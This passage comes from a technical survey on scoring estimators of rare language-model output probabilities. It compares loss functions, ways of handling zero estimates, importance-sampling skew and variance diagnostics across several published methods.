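In the example, only α = 2 gives the ordinary mean, although every member of the family was proper before the rescaling. Parulekar and Liu argue that the multiplier is harmless because it depends on the true probability and not on the estimate. This is correct when p is a known, fixed number: the loss is still lowest at p̂ = p. When p is uncertain, the multiplier is uncertain too, and it is largest in the cases where p is smallest. Setting the expected derivative to zero gives the best report as

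p̂ = E[p^(α−1)] / E[p^(α−2)],

which equals the ordinary mean for every distribution of p only if α = 2. For α = 1.5 it is the geometric mean in the two-value example, and also whenever ln p has a symmetric distribution. The symmetric member of the family then rewards the same report as squared log error does.

No other symmetric loss can avoid this. Let p be equally likely to be a or b, and compare a report p̂ with its mirror image ab/p̂. The first is wrong by the factors p̂/a and p̂/b, and the second by b/p̂ and a/p̂, the same factors inverted and in the opposite order. Any loss that depends only on the ratio of report to truth and treats reciprocal errors equally therefore gives both reports the same expected score. The ordinary mean can't be the only best report, because its mirror image is just as good. In the example, the mirror image of 5.0 × 10⁻⁷ is 2.0 × 10⁻⁹. This fits with a known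 result, discussed in *Proper Scoring Rules and Bregman Divergences* (2015), that the only Bregman divergences unchanged by swapping truth and estimate are the quadratic ones, which depend on scale.

Itakura–Saito is the only Bregman divergence, up to a constant factor, that depends only on the ratio of p to p̂. Multiplying both by any constant c > 0 leaves the integral unchanged only if the weight function w satisfies c²w(ct) = w(t), which means w must be a multiple of 1/t². *Divergence and Sufficiency for Convex Optimization* (2017) derives the same loss from a different requirement, sufficiency, which is roughly that reversible transformations leave the divergence unchanged. *Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules* (2019) finds a similar restriction for rules that score a forecast of a whole distribution. If differences in score grow as some power of the unit of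 measurement, the rule treats all scales alike only when that power is zero.

A researcher therefore has to choose between a proper loss and a symmetric one. Itakura–Saito loss is proper and independent of scale, but asymmetric. Squared log error and the rescaled α = 1.5 loss are symmetric and independent of scale, but they reward reporting a value below the mean when the truth is uncertain.

Itakura–Saito loss is suitable only when the reference probability comes from enough hits. In principle, it can score single outcomes without a reference probability. The penalty is 1/p̂ + ln p̂ if the event occurs and ln p̂ if it doesn't, and the expected penalty is lowest at p̂ = p. But ln p̂ has no lower limit as p̂ approaches zero, so in a sample without a single hit, the lowest estimate would always score best. Buja and colleagues show that the penalty loses its lower limit once the weight rises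 as fast as 1/t² near zero, and they knew of no proposed scoring rule with this property.

### Extra weight on rarer events

A loss that depends only on the ratio of the estimate to the target gives the same relative error equal weight whether the target is 10⁻⁹ or 10⁻⁵. Parulekar and Liu add an optional parameter γ that can make rarer events count more. It changes the multiplier from p^(α−2) to p^(α−2−γ), so at a fixed relative error, each tenfold drop in probability multiplies the loss by 10^γ. They suggest γ = 0 for neutral comparisons, 0.5 to 1 for stress tests of the rarest events, and 1 to 2 for audits of catastrophic risk.

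Even modest values of γ shift most of the weight to the smallest targets. If targets are spread evenly on a log scale from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵, the quarter below 10⁻⁸ carries 69% of the weight at γ = 0.5, 90% at γ = 1 and 99% at γ = 2. These targets also have the noisiest reference probabilities, and Parulekar and Liu caution that γ amplifies this noise.

Extra weight on rare events can also reward low estimates. With Itakura–Saito loss and γ = 1, the best report in the two-value example falls from 5.0 × 10⁻⁷ to 2.0 × 10⁻⁹, because an error counts a thousand times as much if the true probability is 10⁻⁹. This has the same effect as testing on a set with many more rare targets, for which a lower guess would be better on average. A researcher who raises γ out of caution probably doesn't intend this. Choosing γ = α − 2 avoids the problem, since the multiplier is then 1 and the loss is an ordinary Bregman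 divergence. Parulekar and Liu meet this condition in their audit of catastrophic risk, where they use α = 4 and γ = 2.

### Averaging over many targets

A benchmark usually reports the average loss over hundreds of targets, and a few targets can determine the result. With 256 targets, one estimate that is 10,000 times too low adds 39 to the average Itakura–Saito loss, 0.77 to the average rescaled α = 1.5 loss, and 0.33 to the average squared log error.

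This happened in Parulekar and Liu's comparison. They scored uncorrected estimates with Itakura–Saito loss, adding a tiny shift to keep it finite at zero. On the 2-layer model, Quadratic Logit Decomposition had an average loss of 2,017 over the eight input distributions. The hex distribution's loss of about 14,600 accounts for roughly 90% of that average. The loss was below 50 on five of the eight distributions, and the median was about 23. Since hex had only 159 targets on this model, two or three estimates that were a million times too low would be enough to produce its score. The average is therefore a poor measure of how the method performs on a typical target.

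The symmetric loss reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. With α = 1.5, Parulekar and Liu report what they call a near tie on the same model, with 53.7 for Quadratic Logit Decomposition and 50.8 for their splitting method. These scores are averaged over the eight distributions, so the 159 hex targets together count as much as the 256 targets of any other distribution. Weighting every target equally gives the 53 and 40 reported earlier, and excluding hex gives 52 and 19. Whether the result is a tie or a clear win for splitting depends on how much weight hex receives, so a paper should state whether it averages over targets or distributions and show the score for each distribution.

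When the loss has a multiplier, Parulekar and Liu divide the total by the number of targets rather than by the sum of the multipliers. Dividing by the sum would make the score depend on scale again. For example, with α = 1.5, adding one very rare target would increase the divisor and lower the score, even if the method was no more accurate on that target than on the others.

Averages also hide that the better method depends on how rare the target is, as it did in the 2-layer scores by number of hits. In the 4-layer model, splitting has a lower average symmetric loss than the other method (27.6 against 47.0), but a higher loss on targets with reference probabilities above about 5 × 10⁻⁷ (30.7 against 9.9). Splitting is therefore the better choice for estimating probabilities near one in a billion, but the other method is better near one in a million.

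Reporting each power of ten separately, which shows such a crossover directly, also makes γ unnecessary, since readers can give the rarest bands whatever weight they like. Within each band, the median loss and the share of targets that are wrong by more than a factor of 100 in each direction show whether a high average comes from many moderate errors or a few huge ones. (Percentiles are useful for the same reason when a researcher repeats runs on a single target.)

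### Choosing between squared log error and a proper loss

The strongest argument for squared log error is that it is easy to interpret. The square root of the average is a typical error in ln p, and exponentiating that gives the factor by which estimates are typically off. On the 1-layer model, Wu and Hilton's position-by-position importance sampler had an average squared log error of 2.22 after the fitted correction, a typical error of a factor of 4.4. The best constant guess scored 6.47, or a factor of 12.7. The sampler's Itakura–Saito loss of 1.37 can't be converted to a single factor this way, because it could come from estimates that are all 3.7 times too low or all 9.7 times too high.

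Squared log error also separates systematic error from scatter, because its average equals the square of the mean log error plus the variance of the log errors. A method that is always ten times too high has a loss of 5.30, all of it from the mean, and dividing every estimate by ten would remove it. Another method could have the same loss with a mean log error of zero. Its estimates would err in both directions, and multiplying them all by a constant would not reduce the loss.

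The argument for a proper loss is that people add estimates up, or multiply them by a number of runs to predict failures, and the results are right on average only if the estimates behave like means. Itakura–Saito loss also helps because, as explained earlier, unbiased noise in the reference doesn't favour either of two methods on average. Economists face the same kind of noise when they compare forecasts of how much a price will fluctuate, because they never observe the true volatility and have to use a noisy substitute. Patton (2011), in *Volatility forecast comparison using imperfect volatility proxies*, derives the conditions under which a loss ranks forecasts correctly despite that noise.

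Robustness to noise isn't enough to determine which loss to use. Reschenhofer, Mangat and Stark (2020), in *Volatility forecasts, proxies and loss functions*, show that two losses that are both robust in this sense can produce completely contradictory rankings. Squared error and Itakura–Saito loss can rank estimators of rare outputs in opposite orders. For example, if one method is 1% off on a probability of 10⁻⁵ and a thousand times too low on a probability of 10⁻⁹, and another is 10% off at 10⁻⁵ and exact at 10⁻⁹, squared error ranks the first method higher and Itakura–Saito loss ranks the second higher.

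Wu and Hilton scored their methods with both Itakura–Saito loss and squared log error and describe the results as qualitatively identical. Their tables support this, since switching the loss changes which of the two importance samplers is better in only one of the 24 combinations of model and distribution (caps on the 2-layer model). But they corrected the estimates separately for each loss using the true probabilities, which removes much of the systematic error and the extreme underestimates on which the two losses differ most. Their result shows that the choice of loss matters little after such a correction. It can matter a great deal for uncorrected estimates, as shown by the reversal that Parulekar and Liu found under asymmetric penalties.

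Researchers should choose the main loss before they see any results, based on how people will use the estimates. Itakura–Saito loss is better for predicting the number of failures or deciding whether a model is safe enough to release. Squared log error, reported alongside the mean log error, is better for measuring how far off a method is and in which direction. Publishing the reference probability and the raw estimate for every target lets readers calculate any other loss.

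## Handling estimates of zero and the cost of underestimating

A sampling method that never observes the target output returns an estimate of exactly zero, however common that output really is. This can happen often even when the method searches well. Suppose an importance sampler makes an event with probability 10⁻⁹ ten thousand times more common, so that it occurs in one draw in 100,000. With 65,536 draws per run, the event still never occurs in about 52% of runs. Wu and Hilton point out that finding inputs that produce the target output is at least as hard as the search in adversarial training, where developers look for inputs that make a model misbehave so that they can train on them.

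Squared log error and Itakura–Saito loss are infinite when p̂ is zero and p is not. One estimate of zero among 256 targets makes the average infinite, so a method with one zero gets the same score as a method with 200. Every member of the power family with α ≥ 1 has this problem. Members with α below 1 give a finite penalty, but they penalise overestimates more than underestimates. A comparison therefore needs a rule for zeros, and that rule can change which method scores best.

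### Fitting a correction to the estimates

Wu and Hilton pass every estimate x through a fitted map before they score it:

x → a·xᶜ + b.

They choose a, b and c to minimise the loss, separately for each method and input distribution. On a log scale, a shifts all the estimates by the same amount and c stretches or compresses them. The constant b sets a floor, so an estimate of zero becomes b while larger estimates hardly change. To limit overfitting, they use leave-one-out cross-validation, fitting the map to all the targets except one, scoring the one left out, and repeating this for every target.

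If b affected only the zeros, the value of b that minimises Itakura–Saito loss would be the average reference probability of the targets that received a zero. Each zero would then be scored as a constant guess of that average. A method that returned zero for every target would score the same as the best constant guess, whose loss averages between 2.5 and 2.6 depending on the model.

This is a reasonable way to treat a zero because it carries little information. If the targets are spread evenly on a log scale from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵, their mean probability is 1.09 × 10⁻⁶. After 65,536 naive samples without a hit, the mean falls only to about 8.5 × 10⁻⁷.

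But the map also corrects errors unrelated to zeros. A method that is always 100 times too high has an Itakura–Saito loss of 3.62 on every target. Setting a = 0.01, b = 0 and c = 1 makes all its estimates exact and reduces the loss to zero. Cross-validation doesn't prevent this, because the estimate for the held-out target has the same bias as the others. The exponent can correct even larger errors. A method that always returned √p would be about 30,000 times too high at 10⁻⁹ and about 300 times too high at 10⁻⁵, but c = 2 would make its estimates exact. The score therefore measures how well the estimates predict p after calibration, which can be very different from how accurate they were before it.

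The map also limits how badly a method can score. Setting a = 0 turns every estimate into the same constant, so no method can score worse than a constant guess, apart from small cross-validation losses. On the caps distribution and the 1-layer model, the random-walk importance sampler had a corrected loss of 2.40, against 2.66 for the constant guess. Parulekar and Liu scored the same sampler at the same temperature without a correction. They used a version of Itakura–Saito loss that stays finite at zero, and the sampler's loss was 1.6 million.

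Their main objection to the map, given earlier, is that it changes the estimates using reference probabilities that a real user wouldn't have. Wu and Hilton's simplest baseline, Gaussian Logit Difference, summarises the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit by its mean and standard deviation, then converts these into a probability using a formula with four parameters fitted to reference probabilities. In that form, it can't give an estimate without those probabilities.

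A user could instead fit the map on more common outputs, whose probabilities naive sampling can measure, and apply it to the rare ones. This works only if the bias is the same for both. Parulekar and Liu found that Quadratic Logit Decomposition overestimates most on the rarest targets, so a correction fitted to common outputs would probably be too small. A value of b fitted to common outputs would also be far too high for rare ones. A benchmark can measure the effect of this mismatch by fitting the map on targets with probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³ and scoring it on the rarer ones.

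### Adding a small constant to the loss

Parulekar and Liu leave the estimates alone and change the loss. They replace the power family's weight t^(−α) with (t + ε)^(−α), where ε is a small positive number:

B_ε(p, p̂) = ∫ (t − p)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, for t from p to p̂.

As before, they multiply the result by p^(α−2) to make targets of different rarity comparable. Substituting s = t + ε shows that B_ε is the original loss with ε added to both the truth and the estimate. B_ε therefore penalizes an estimate of zero about as much as the original loss penalizes an estimate of ε. It also penalizes estimates far below ε, such as 10⁻³⁰, about as much as zero, which is sensible because they are just as misleading.

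For α = 2, the penalty for an estimate of zero is

∫ (p − t)/(t + ε)² dt, for t from 0 to p, = p/ε − ln(1 + p/ε).

For α = 1.5, the rescaled penalty is

2(√(p + ε) − √ε)² / √(pε),

which is close to 2√(p/ε) − 4 when p is much larger than ε. Both penalties grow with p. With α = 1.5 and ε = 3.5 × 10⁻¹², a zero costs about 30 at p = 10⁻⁹ and about 3,400 at p = 10⁻⁵. One zero on a target at 10⁻⁵ therefore adds as much to the average as 112 zeros on targets at 10⁻⁹. A zero is arguably a worse mistake when the event is more common, but the size of this difference comes only from α and ε. At 10⁻⁹ the penalty is fairly mild, about the same as for an estimate 290 times too high.

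A large ε would swamp the smallest probabilities, and the loss would no longer depend mainly on the ratio of p̂ to p. Let p_min be the lowest reference probability in the test set and m_max the largest factor of error for which the loss should keep this property. Parulekar and Liu prove that the shift changes the loss by at most a fraction η if

ε ≤ (p_min/m_max) · [(1 − η)^(−1/α) − 1].

With p_min = 10⁻⁹, m_max = 10, η = 5% and α = 1.5, the limit is 3.5 × 10⁻¹², the value they use in their main comparison. They also suggest a simpler default, ε = 0.01 · p_min/m_max, which gives 10⁻¹² here and roughly doubles the penalty for a zero. Both rules keep the loss nearly unchanged for moderate errors, but neither is based on how large the penalty for a zero should be.

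Parulekar and Liu varied ε over four orders of magnitude to see whether it affected their results. With α = 1.5, their splitting method had the lowest loss on the 1-layer and 4-layer models at every value of ε, and it remained level with Quadratic Logit Decomposition on the 2-layer model. With α = 2, Quadratic Logit Decomposition had the lowest loss on all three models at the value used in the main comparison and at every larger value. But the losses of the two importance samplers fell steeply as ε grew, and at the largest values their ranking against the other methods changed. Their losses fell because, when p is much larger than ε, making ε a hundred times larger divides the penalty for an estimate of zero by about ten at α = 1.5 and by about a hundred at α = 2. The shifted loss can therefore rank methods that rarely return zero, but if a method often returns zero, its rank depends on the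 arbitrary choice of ε.

The treatment of zeros probably explains much of why the two papers disagree about importance sampling. With the fitted map, both importance samplers had a lower average loss than Quadratic Logit Decomposition on all three models, but with the shifted loss and no correction, their average loss was higher, by a factor of more than 100 at α = 2. Parulekar and Liu also fixed a bug that had made Quadratic Logit Decomposition less accurate, so the treatment of zeros may not explain all of the disagreement.

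The paper that introduced Quadratic Logit Decomposition says the method avoids zero estimates, but the published scores imply that it returned at least one. With 65,536 real samples, the method's smallest nonzero estimate is 1/65,536², or 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁰, so for a target of at most 10⁻⁵, a nonzero estimate can be at most 43,000 times too low. On the 159 hex targets of the 2-layer model, the average loss at α = 2 was about 14,600. Without any zeros, reaching that average would take at least 54 errors, even if each were the maximum size. Those 54 errors would raise the average loss at α = 1.5 to about 139, more than twice the published 66.

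### Percentiles, zero rates and upper limits

When researchers repeat an estimate many times, they can count each zero as an infinite error and report a percentile instead of an average. Yang and colleagues use quantile log error, the 95th percentile of the distance in orders of magnitude between the estimate and the true probability. If zeros count as infinite errors, this percentile is finite only when fewer than about 5% of runs return zero. For independent draws from a fixed proposal, that requires an average of at least about three hits per run. The percentile needs no arbitrary constant, but it is infinite whether a method returns zero in 6% of runs or in all of them.

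Reporting the rate of zeros separately fills this gap. Liu and colleagues do this for a test in which a small model continues a children's story. The event is a toxic continuation, which has a reference probability of 1.24 × 10⁻⁵. Each method had 14,336 samples per run.

| Method | Runs that returned zero |
|---|---|
| Weighted ensemble, best grouping | 2.9% |
| Weighted ensemble, grouped by toxicity score | 5.9% |
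| Angell and colleagues' importance sampler | 10.9% |
| Twisted SMC, which learns to steer generation towards the event | 12.5% |
| Weighted ensemble, random grouping | 91.2% |

Naive sampling with the same budget would return zero in about 84% of runs, so grouping the partial answers at random seems no better than not grouping them. A table of zero rates should include this figure for comparison and give the number of runs behind each rate. The paper describes 40 runs, but all the weighted-ensemble rates are multiples of 1/34.

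The random grouping also shows why researchers shouldn't leave zeros out of an average, since doing so would make an unbiased method look badly biased. Its mean estimate over all runs was 2.14 × 10⁻⁵, less than twice the reference. But 91.2% of the runs returned zero, so the others must have averaged about 2.4 × 10⁻⁴, roughly 20 times the reference.

Relative error, the distance between the mean estimate and the truth as a percentage of the truth, also understates how badly an estimator fails when it returns zero, because it can't exceed 100% for an underestimate. In another test, Liu and colleagues estimated how often Llama-3.1-8B gives a harmful reply to a request about illegal goods, with a reference probability of 2.5 × 10⁻³. Twisted SMC returned zero in all five runs, for a relative error of 100%. Angell and colleagues' sampler gave an average estimate 2.3 times the reference probability,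 for a relative error of 128.8%, so by this measure it did worse than Twisted SMC. Naive sampling with the same number of draws, 1,024, would have found at least one harmful reply in 92% of runs.

A researcher can also replace a zero with an upper confidence limit. If n independent draws contain no hit, the 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this had only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

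because −ln 0.05 is almost exactly 3. With 65,536 naive samples the limit is 4.6 × 10⁻⁵.

This limit doesn't carry over directly to importance sampling, where 3/n limits the event's probability under the proposal, which can be much higher or lower than p. If the weight of every input or answer in the event is at most W, then p is at most 3W/n, but the researcher usually doesn't know W. The researcher can instead draw a fraction δ of the samples from the original distribution and compute every weight using the resulting mixture as the proposal. No weight can then exceed 1/δ, so the limit is 3/(δn), or 6/n if half the samples come from the original distribution. A sampler based on a random walk needs a larger limit because its successive samples depend on one another.

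The next table compares the loss for a single estimate of zero under several of these conventions. The constant guess is 1.09 × 10⁻⁶, the mean for evenly spread targets.

| Treatment of a zero | p = 10⁻⁹ | p = 10⁻⁷ | p = 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Itakura–Saito loss, unchanged | infinite | infinite | infinite |
| Shifted loss, α = 2, ε = 3.3 × 10⁻¹³ | 3,022 | 303,000 | 30 million |
| Shifted loss, α = 1.5, ε = 3.5 × 10⁻¹² | 30 | 334 | 3,377 |
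| Replaced by the constant guess, Itakura–Saito loss | 6.0 | 1.5 | 6.0 |
| Replaced by 3/n with n = 65,536, Itakura–Saito loss | 9.7 | 5.1 | 0.7 |

The shifted loss penalizes an estimate of zero most when the event is relatively common. If the upper limit replaces the zero, the penalty is larger for rarer events, because the limit is only 4.6 times too high at a probability of 10⁻⁵ but 46,000 times too high at 10⁻⁹. The limit is useful for showing which probabilities the sample rules out, but as an estimate it is nearly always much too high.

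### When underestimates cost more

Underestimates give false reassurance and overestimates cause false alarms, as in the earlier example of a developer deciding whether to release a model. Parulekar and Liu compared their splitting method with Quadratic Logit Decomposition under a loss that treats both errors almost equally (α = 1.5) and one that penalises underestimates more (α = 2). The table gives the average loss over the eight input distributions.

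| Model | Decomposition, α = 1.5 | Splitting, α = 1.5 | Decomposition, α = 2 | Splitting, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-layer | 67.3 | 17.3 | 7.9 | 670 |
| 2-layer | 53.7 | 50.8 | 2,017 | 20,500 |
| 4-layer | 47.0 | 27.6 | 857 | 4,547 |

Splitting leads or ties in the near-symmetric comparison (α = 1.5) and clearly loses in the other (α = 2). It has the lower loss in 20 of the 24 combinations of model and distribution at α = 1.5 and in none at α = 2, so the reversal isn't due to a few unusual distributions.

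Quadratic Logit Decomposition has the lowest loss at α = 2 because it usually overestimates. On the colon distribution and the 1-layer model, its loss of 5.3 equals the loss from overestimating every probability by a factor of about 550. Splitting's loss at α = 1.5 on the same targets corresponds to a typical error of a factor of 24, but its loss at α = 2 is 11.4. Its estimates are centred closer to the truth but more scattered, and a few large underestimates account for most of its average loss. Giving rarer targets more weight narrows the decomposition's lead at α = 2, because the decomposition overestimates those targets most, but doesn't reverse the order.

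A method can do well at α = 2 without using any information about the targets. Suppose a method reports 4.6 × 10⁻⁵, the upper limit from the previous section, for every target. If the targets are spread evenly on a log scale, this constant guess has an average loss of about 5.1 at α = 2, lower than either method's average on any of the three models. At α = 1.5, its average loss is about 88, higher than all of theirs. A good score under an asymmetric loss is therefore weak evidence that a method can tell a one-in-a-million event from a one-in-a-billion one. Researchers should always include the score of the best constant guess for comparison.

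### Caution in the loss or in the decision

Parulekar and Liu conclude that the choice of estimator should depend on how people will use it. They suggest α = 1.5 for comparing methods, 1.7 to 2.2 for overseeing a product, and 3 to 6 for auditing catastrophic risks. A user can also derive α by deciding how much more heavily to penalize an underestimate than an overestimate of the same size. To penalize a tenfold underestimate ten times as heavily as a tenfold overestimate, α must be about 2.24. The same α makes the ratio about 2 for errors of a factor of two and nearly 120 for errors of a factor of 100, so this family can't provide the same ratio for errors of every size.

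The best argument for building caution into the loss is that a release rule may use an estimate directly, with nobody adding a safety margin. The people who develop an estimator also know more about its errors than someone who sees only the final number.

But a decision-maker can usually account for unequal costs without changing the estimate. In the release example from the previous section, the developer breaks even when p equals a threshold t. If failures become a hundred times as costly, t falls by the same factor. The developer then only has to compare the mean of p with t, because the expected cost of failures is proportional to that mean. Raising the estimate as well would count the same cost twice. If an estimator is typically 100 times too high and the decision-maker adds a tenfold margin, they will reject models up to 1,000 times safer than necessary.

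The bias of Quadratic Logit Decomposition varies with rarity, so users can't divide it out as they could a known, constant margin. The bias is largest for the rarest targets, so it also makes rare and less rare outputs look more alike, which is a problem for auditors deciding which to investigate first.

The rescaled losses with α above 2 reward overestimation for its own sake. Itakura–Saito loss (α = 2) doesn't, since the best report is the mean of p, but a method with occasional large underestimates can still often improve its score by multiplying all its estimates by a modest constant. Suppose a method is exact on 99% of targets and 1,000 times too low on the rest. Its average Itakura–Saito loss is 9.9, worse than the 5.3 of a method that is always 550 times too high. Multiplying all the first method's estimates by 11 reduces its loss to 2.3. A user would have to learn that multiplier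 from more common outputs, where the errors may be different, as with the fitted map.

When the harm is not proportional to the number of failures, a decision-maker needs to know how uncertain p is as well as its mean. For example, if a single failure would be as bad as a thousand, the decision depends on the chance of at least one failure in N runs, 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, which hardly changes once p is well above 1/N. An estimator can convey its uncertainty by reporting a 95% upper limit beside its estimate. A benchmark should score the two numbers separately. It should score the estimate with Itakura–Saito loss. It should score the limit by how often the true probability exceeds it, which should be about 5% of the time, and by how far above the true probability the limit usually is.

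## Measuring how much an estimator varies from run to run

Papers usually show an estimator's errors in a scatter plot with one dot per target, placing its estimate against its reference probability. A dot's distance from the diagonal, where the two agree, combines three errors. For run k on target i,

log₁₀ p̂ᵢₖ − log₁₀ p_ref,ᵢ = bᵢ + rᵢₖ − nᵢ.

Here bᵢ is the log error that would remain after averaging the estimates from infinitely many runs, rᵢₖ is the extra error from randomness in run k, and nᵢ is the log error of the reference probability. One run per target isn't enough to separate these three errors. Averaging more runs reduces r and a larger reference sample reduces n, but only a better method reduces b.

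### Separating runs from targets

Parulekar and Liu ran their splitting method and Quadratic Logit Decomposition five times each on 264 targets. Of these, 240 were spread over the range of probabilities, with 24 from each of ten combinations of model and input distribution. The other 24 were the targets that splitting had underestimated most in the main experiment, eight from each of the three combinations where this happened most often. If chance had caused those underestimates, the estimates from new runs would have been closer to the reference.

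On a typical target, the standard deviation of log₁₀ p̂ over the five runs was at most 0.10 for splitting, a factor of 1.26, and at most 0.04 for the decomposition. The average error varied far more between targets. The largest standard deviation given earlier, 3.1, is a factor of about 1,300. Differences between runs made up at most 1.2% of the total variance in any combination, so averaging any number of runs would reduce the scatter by less than 1%.

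Both methods are therefore repeatable but often wrong. Someone who ran either of them five times on one target would get five similar answers and could easily assume they were accurate.

The experiment left out the importance samplers, whose runs probably vary the most. It may also understate the spread of the two methods it included. Both start from a stored set of activations that all targets share, and the decomposition is deterministic given those activations. If the five runs also shared the stored set, the measured spread leaves out the variation between samples of inputs.

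### Why importance-sampling estimates are skewed

The importance weight of an answer is a product of one ratio per token, so its logarithm is a sum of many terms. If these terms are only weakly related, the sum is roughly normal. The weight then has a long upper tail, so its mean can be far above its median.

Suppose every draw produces the event, and the natural logarithms of the ratios are independent and normal with standard deviation 0.3. A typical ratio is then off by a factor of about 1.35. After L tokens, the logarithm of the weight has variance σ² = 0.09L, and the median weight is e^(−σ²/2) times the mean.

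| Tokens | Median weight as a fraction of the mean | Share of draws that supply half the total | Draws needed for a relative error of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.64 | 17% | 146 |
| 50 | 0.11 | 1.7% | 8,900 |
| 100 | 0.011 | 0.13% | 810,000 |

With 100 tokens and 200 draws per run, about three runs in four contain none of the draws that supply half the total. Those runs return about half the true probability on average, and a few of the others return estimates that are far too high.

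Uneven coverage of an event's causes skews the estimates even more. In a lopsided version of the earlier two-route example, p is 10⁻⁶, with 2 × 10⁻⁷ from an easy route and 8 × 10⁻⁷ from a hard route. The proposal follows the easy route in half of its draws and the hard route in one draw in 100,000. This makes the easy route 2.5 million times as likely as under the original distribution and the hard route 12.5 times as likely, so a draw by the easy route has a weight of 4 × 10⁻⁷ and one by the hard route has a weight of 0.08.

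In a run of 1,000 draws, there is a 99% chance that no draw follows the hard route, and the estimate is then about 0.2p. In nearly all the remaining runs, one draw follows it, and the estimate is about 80.2p. The average is

0.99 × 0.2p + 0.01 × 80.2p = p,

so the estimator is unbiased, although 99 runs in 100 are five times too low.

### Relative mean squared error

The usual measure of an estimator's accuracy over repeated runs is relative mean squared error, the average of (p̂/p − 1)². For an unbiased estimator, it equals the square of the relative error. Yang and colleagues argue that measurements of it are unstable for rare events. An underestimate adds at most 1 to the sum, while an estimate of 10p adds 81 and an estimate of 100p adds 9,801. The result therefore depends mainly on the highest estimates, which a small set of runs may not include.

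In the two-route example, the true relative mean squared error is about 64, but no set of 20 runs can give a measured value near that. In 82% of sets, no run contains a draw by the hard route, and the measured value is 0.64. If one run contains such a draw, the measured value jumps to 314. A rival method that always returned 2p would have a value of 1, so it would look worse than the importance sampler in 82% of comparisons, even though the sampler's true value is about 64 times as high.

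The cap on underestimates also lets a useless method score well. Always returning zero gives a relative mean squared error of exactly 1, while naive sampling with 65,536 samples gives about 15,000 for a probability of 10⁻⁹. Yang and colleagues saw a similar effect in their results. Among tokens whose probabilities covered six orders of magnitude, the largest apparent improvement over naive sampling was for "TheNitrome", which had the worst estimates, widely scattered and mostly too low.

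### Quantile log error

Yang and colleagues avoid these problems by using quantile log error, the 95th percentile of |log₁₀(p̂/p)| over repeated runs, counting estimates of zero as infinite errors. A value of 1 means at least 95% of runs are within a factor of ten of the truth. In the two-route example, the quantile log error is 0.70, or the usual factor of five. About 98% of sets of 20 runs give a value close to that, so the measure is much more stable here than relative mean squared error.

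The measure is this stable because it ignores how bad the worst 5% of runs are. The value would still be 0.70 if one run in 100 were 80 million times too high instead of 80. A method that is exact in 96% of runs and returns zero in the other 4% has a perfect quantile log error of 0. If a developer used it once on each of 1,000 dangerous behaviours, it would give about 40 of them a probability of zero.

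Quantile log error also describes an estimator's error at only one sample size. The rival estimator, which always returns 2p, has a quantile log error of 0.30, better than the importance sampler's 0.70. But averaging 1,000 runs of the importance sampler would reduce its relative error to about 25%, while the rival's average would still be twice the true probability. A comparison should therefore report quantile log error at several sample sizes.

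The meaning of the percentile depends on which steps the researcher repeats. For each token event, Yang and colleagues trained one proposal, froze it, and drew 500 batches of 128 samples from it. The spread of the 500 estimates measures variation from sampling, but not from training. If one training run in ten produced a proposal that undersamples an important route, a user would face that risk, but repeated batches from a single proposal couldn't measure it.

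The number of separate estimates also falls as the sample size grows. The same 64,000 samples make 500 estimates of 128 samples each but only 15 of 4,096, the number of samples the method needed for "the", "was" and "connect" in any order. Yang and colleagues resampled their stored results to study sample sizes above 64,000. Resampling can't add a rare contribution missing from those results, and they caution that the resulting figures are not statistical lower bounds on the savings.

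### Effective sample size and other diagnostics

Repeating runs takes a lot of compute, so researchers also look for warning signs within a single run. Yang and colleagues give a formula that shows what to look for. Let h be the hit rate, the fraction of the proposal's draws in which the event occurs, and let v be the variance of the hits' weights divided by the square of their mean. With N draws,

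(relative error)² = [(1 − h)/h + v/h] / N.

The first term is large when hits are scarce, and the second is large when their weights are uneven. The effective sample size measures how uneven they are. For the weights w of the hits, it is

(Σw)² / Σw².

This equals the number of hits if all the weights are equal, and is close to 1 if a single weight dominates. Dividing it by the number of hits gives an estimate of 1/(1 + v).

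In 99% of runs in the two-route example, about 500 of the 1,000 draws are hits and all have the same weight. The effective sample size then equals the number of hits, which is the best possible result, although the true value of 1/(1 + v) is about 1/32,000. In the other runs, a single weight of 0.08 is far larger than the rest, and the effective sample size falls to about 1. The effective sample size therefore reveals the problem only in runs that have found the missing route. The hit rate doesn't reveal it in any run, because it is always about 50%.

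This is because both sums contain only the samples the run drew, so a failure region it never reached adds nothing to either. Another common check is whether the weights of all draws, including those without the event, average 1. It doesn't help here, because missing the hard route would change that average by less than a millionth.

Yang and colleagues use the effective sample size to adjust their training, aiming for an effective sample size of one tenth the number of hits. They report hit rates of about 30% for two rare tokens. At that hit rate, a proposal that truly met the target would have a relative error of about 50% with 128 samples, and most estimates would be within a factor of two or three of the true probability. For the 60 GPT-2 events with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷, the quantile log error with 128 samples averaged 1.17, a factor of 15. Some proposals may have missed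 the target, but a gap like this is also to be expected if batches of 128 rarely include the largest weights.

Liu and colleagues report several diagnostics for their test with toxic story continuations. In the table, the error of the mean is the distance between the average estimate and the reference probability of 1.24 × 10⁻⁵. The standard error of that average is calculated from the reported spread over 40 runs. Both are percentages of the reference probability.

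| Method | Standard deviation over runs | Error of the mean | Standard error of the mean | Hit rate | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted ensemble, best grouping | 2.00 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.2% | 26% | 76.7% | 752 |
| Weighted ensemble, grouped by toxicity score | 4.79 × 10⁻⁵ | 49.7% | 61% | 97.3% | 751 |
| Angell and colleagues' importance sampler | 3.72 × 10⁻⁵ | 34.7% | 47% | 45.0% | 747 |
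| Twisted SMC | 4.31 × 10⁻⁵ | 10.5% | 55% | 44.7% | 732 |
| Weighted ensemble, random grouping | 7.00 × 10⁻⁵ | 72.8% | 89% | 0.1% | 4,085 |

The random grouping has by far the highest effective sample size, 4,085, even though it nearly always returned zero. This figure probably measures how even the weights are over all samples, and a grouping that favours no particular answers leaves them fairly even. Liu and colleagues describe the figure as the effective number of rare-event samples, but it can't be a count of hits alone, because a hit rate of 0.1% among 14,336 samples means about 14 hits.

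The hit rate is also a poor guide to run-to-run variation. Grouping by toxicity score gives the highest hit rate, but its estimates vary more than twice as much as those of the best grouping. Many of its hits may be continuations of the same few partial answers, which would make them far less informative than independent hits.

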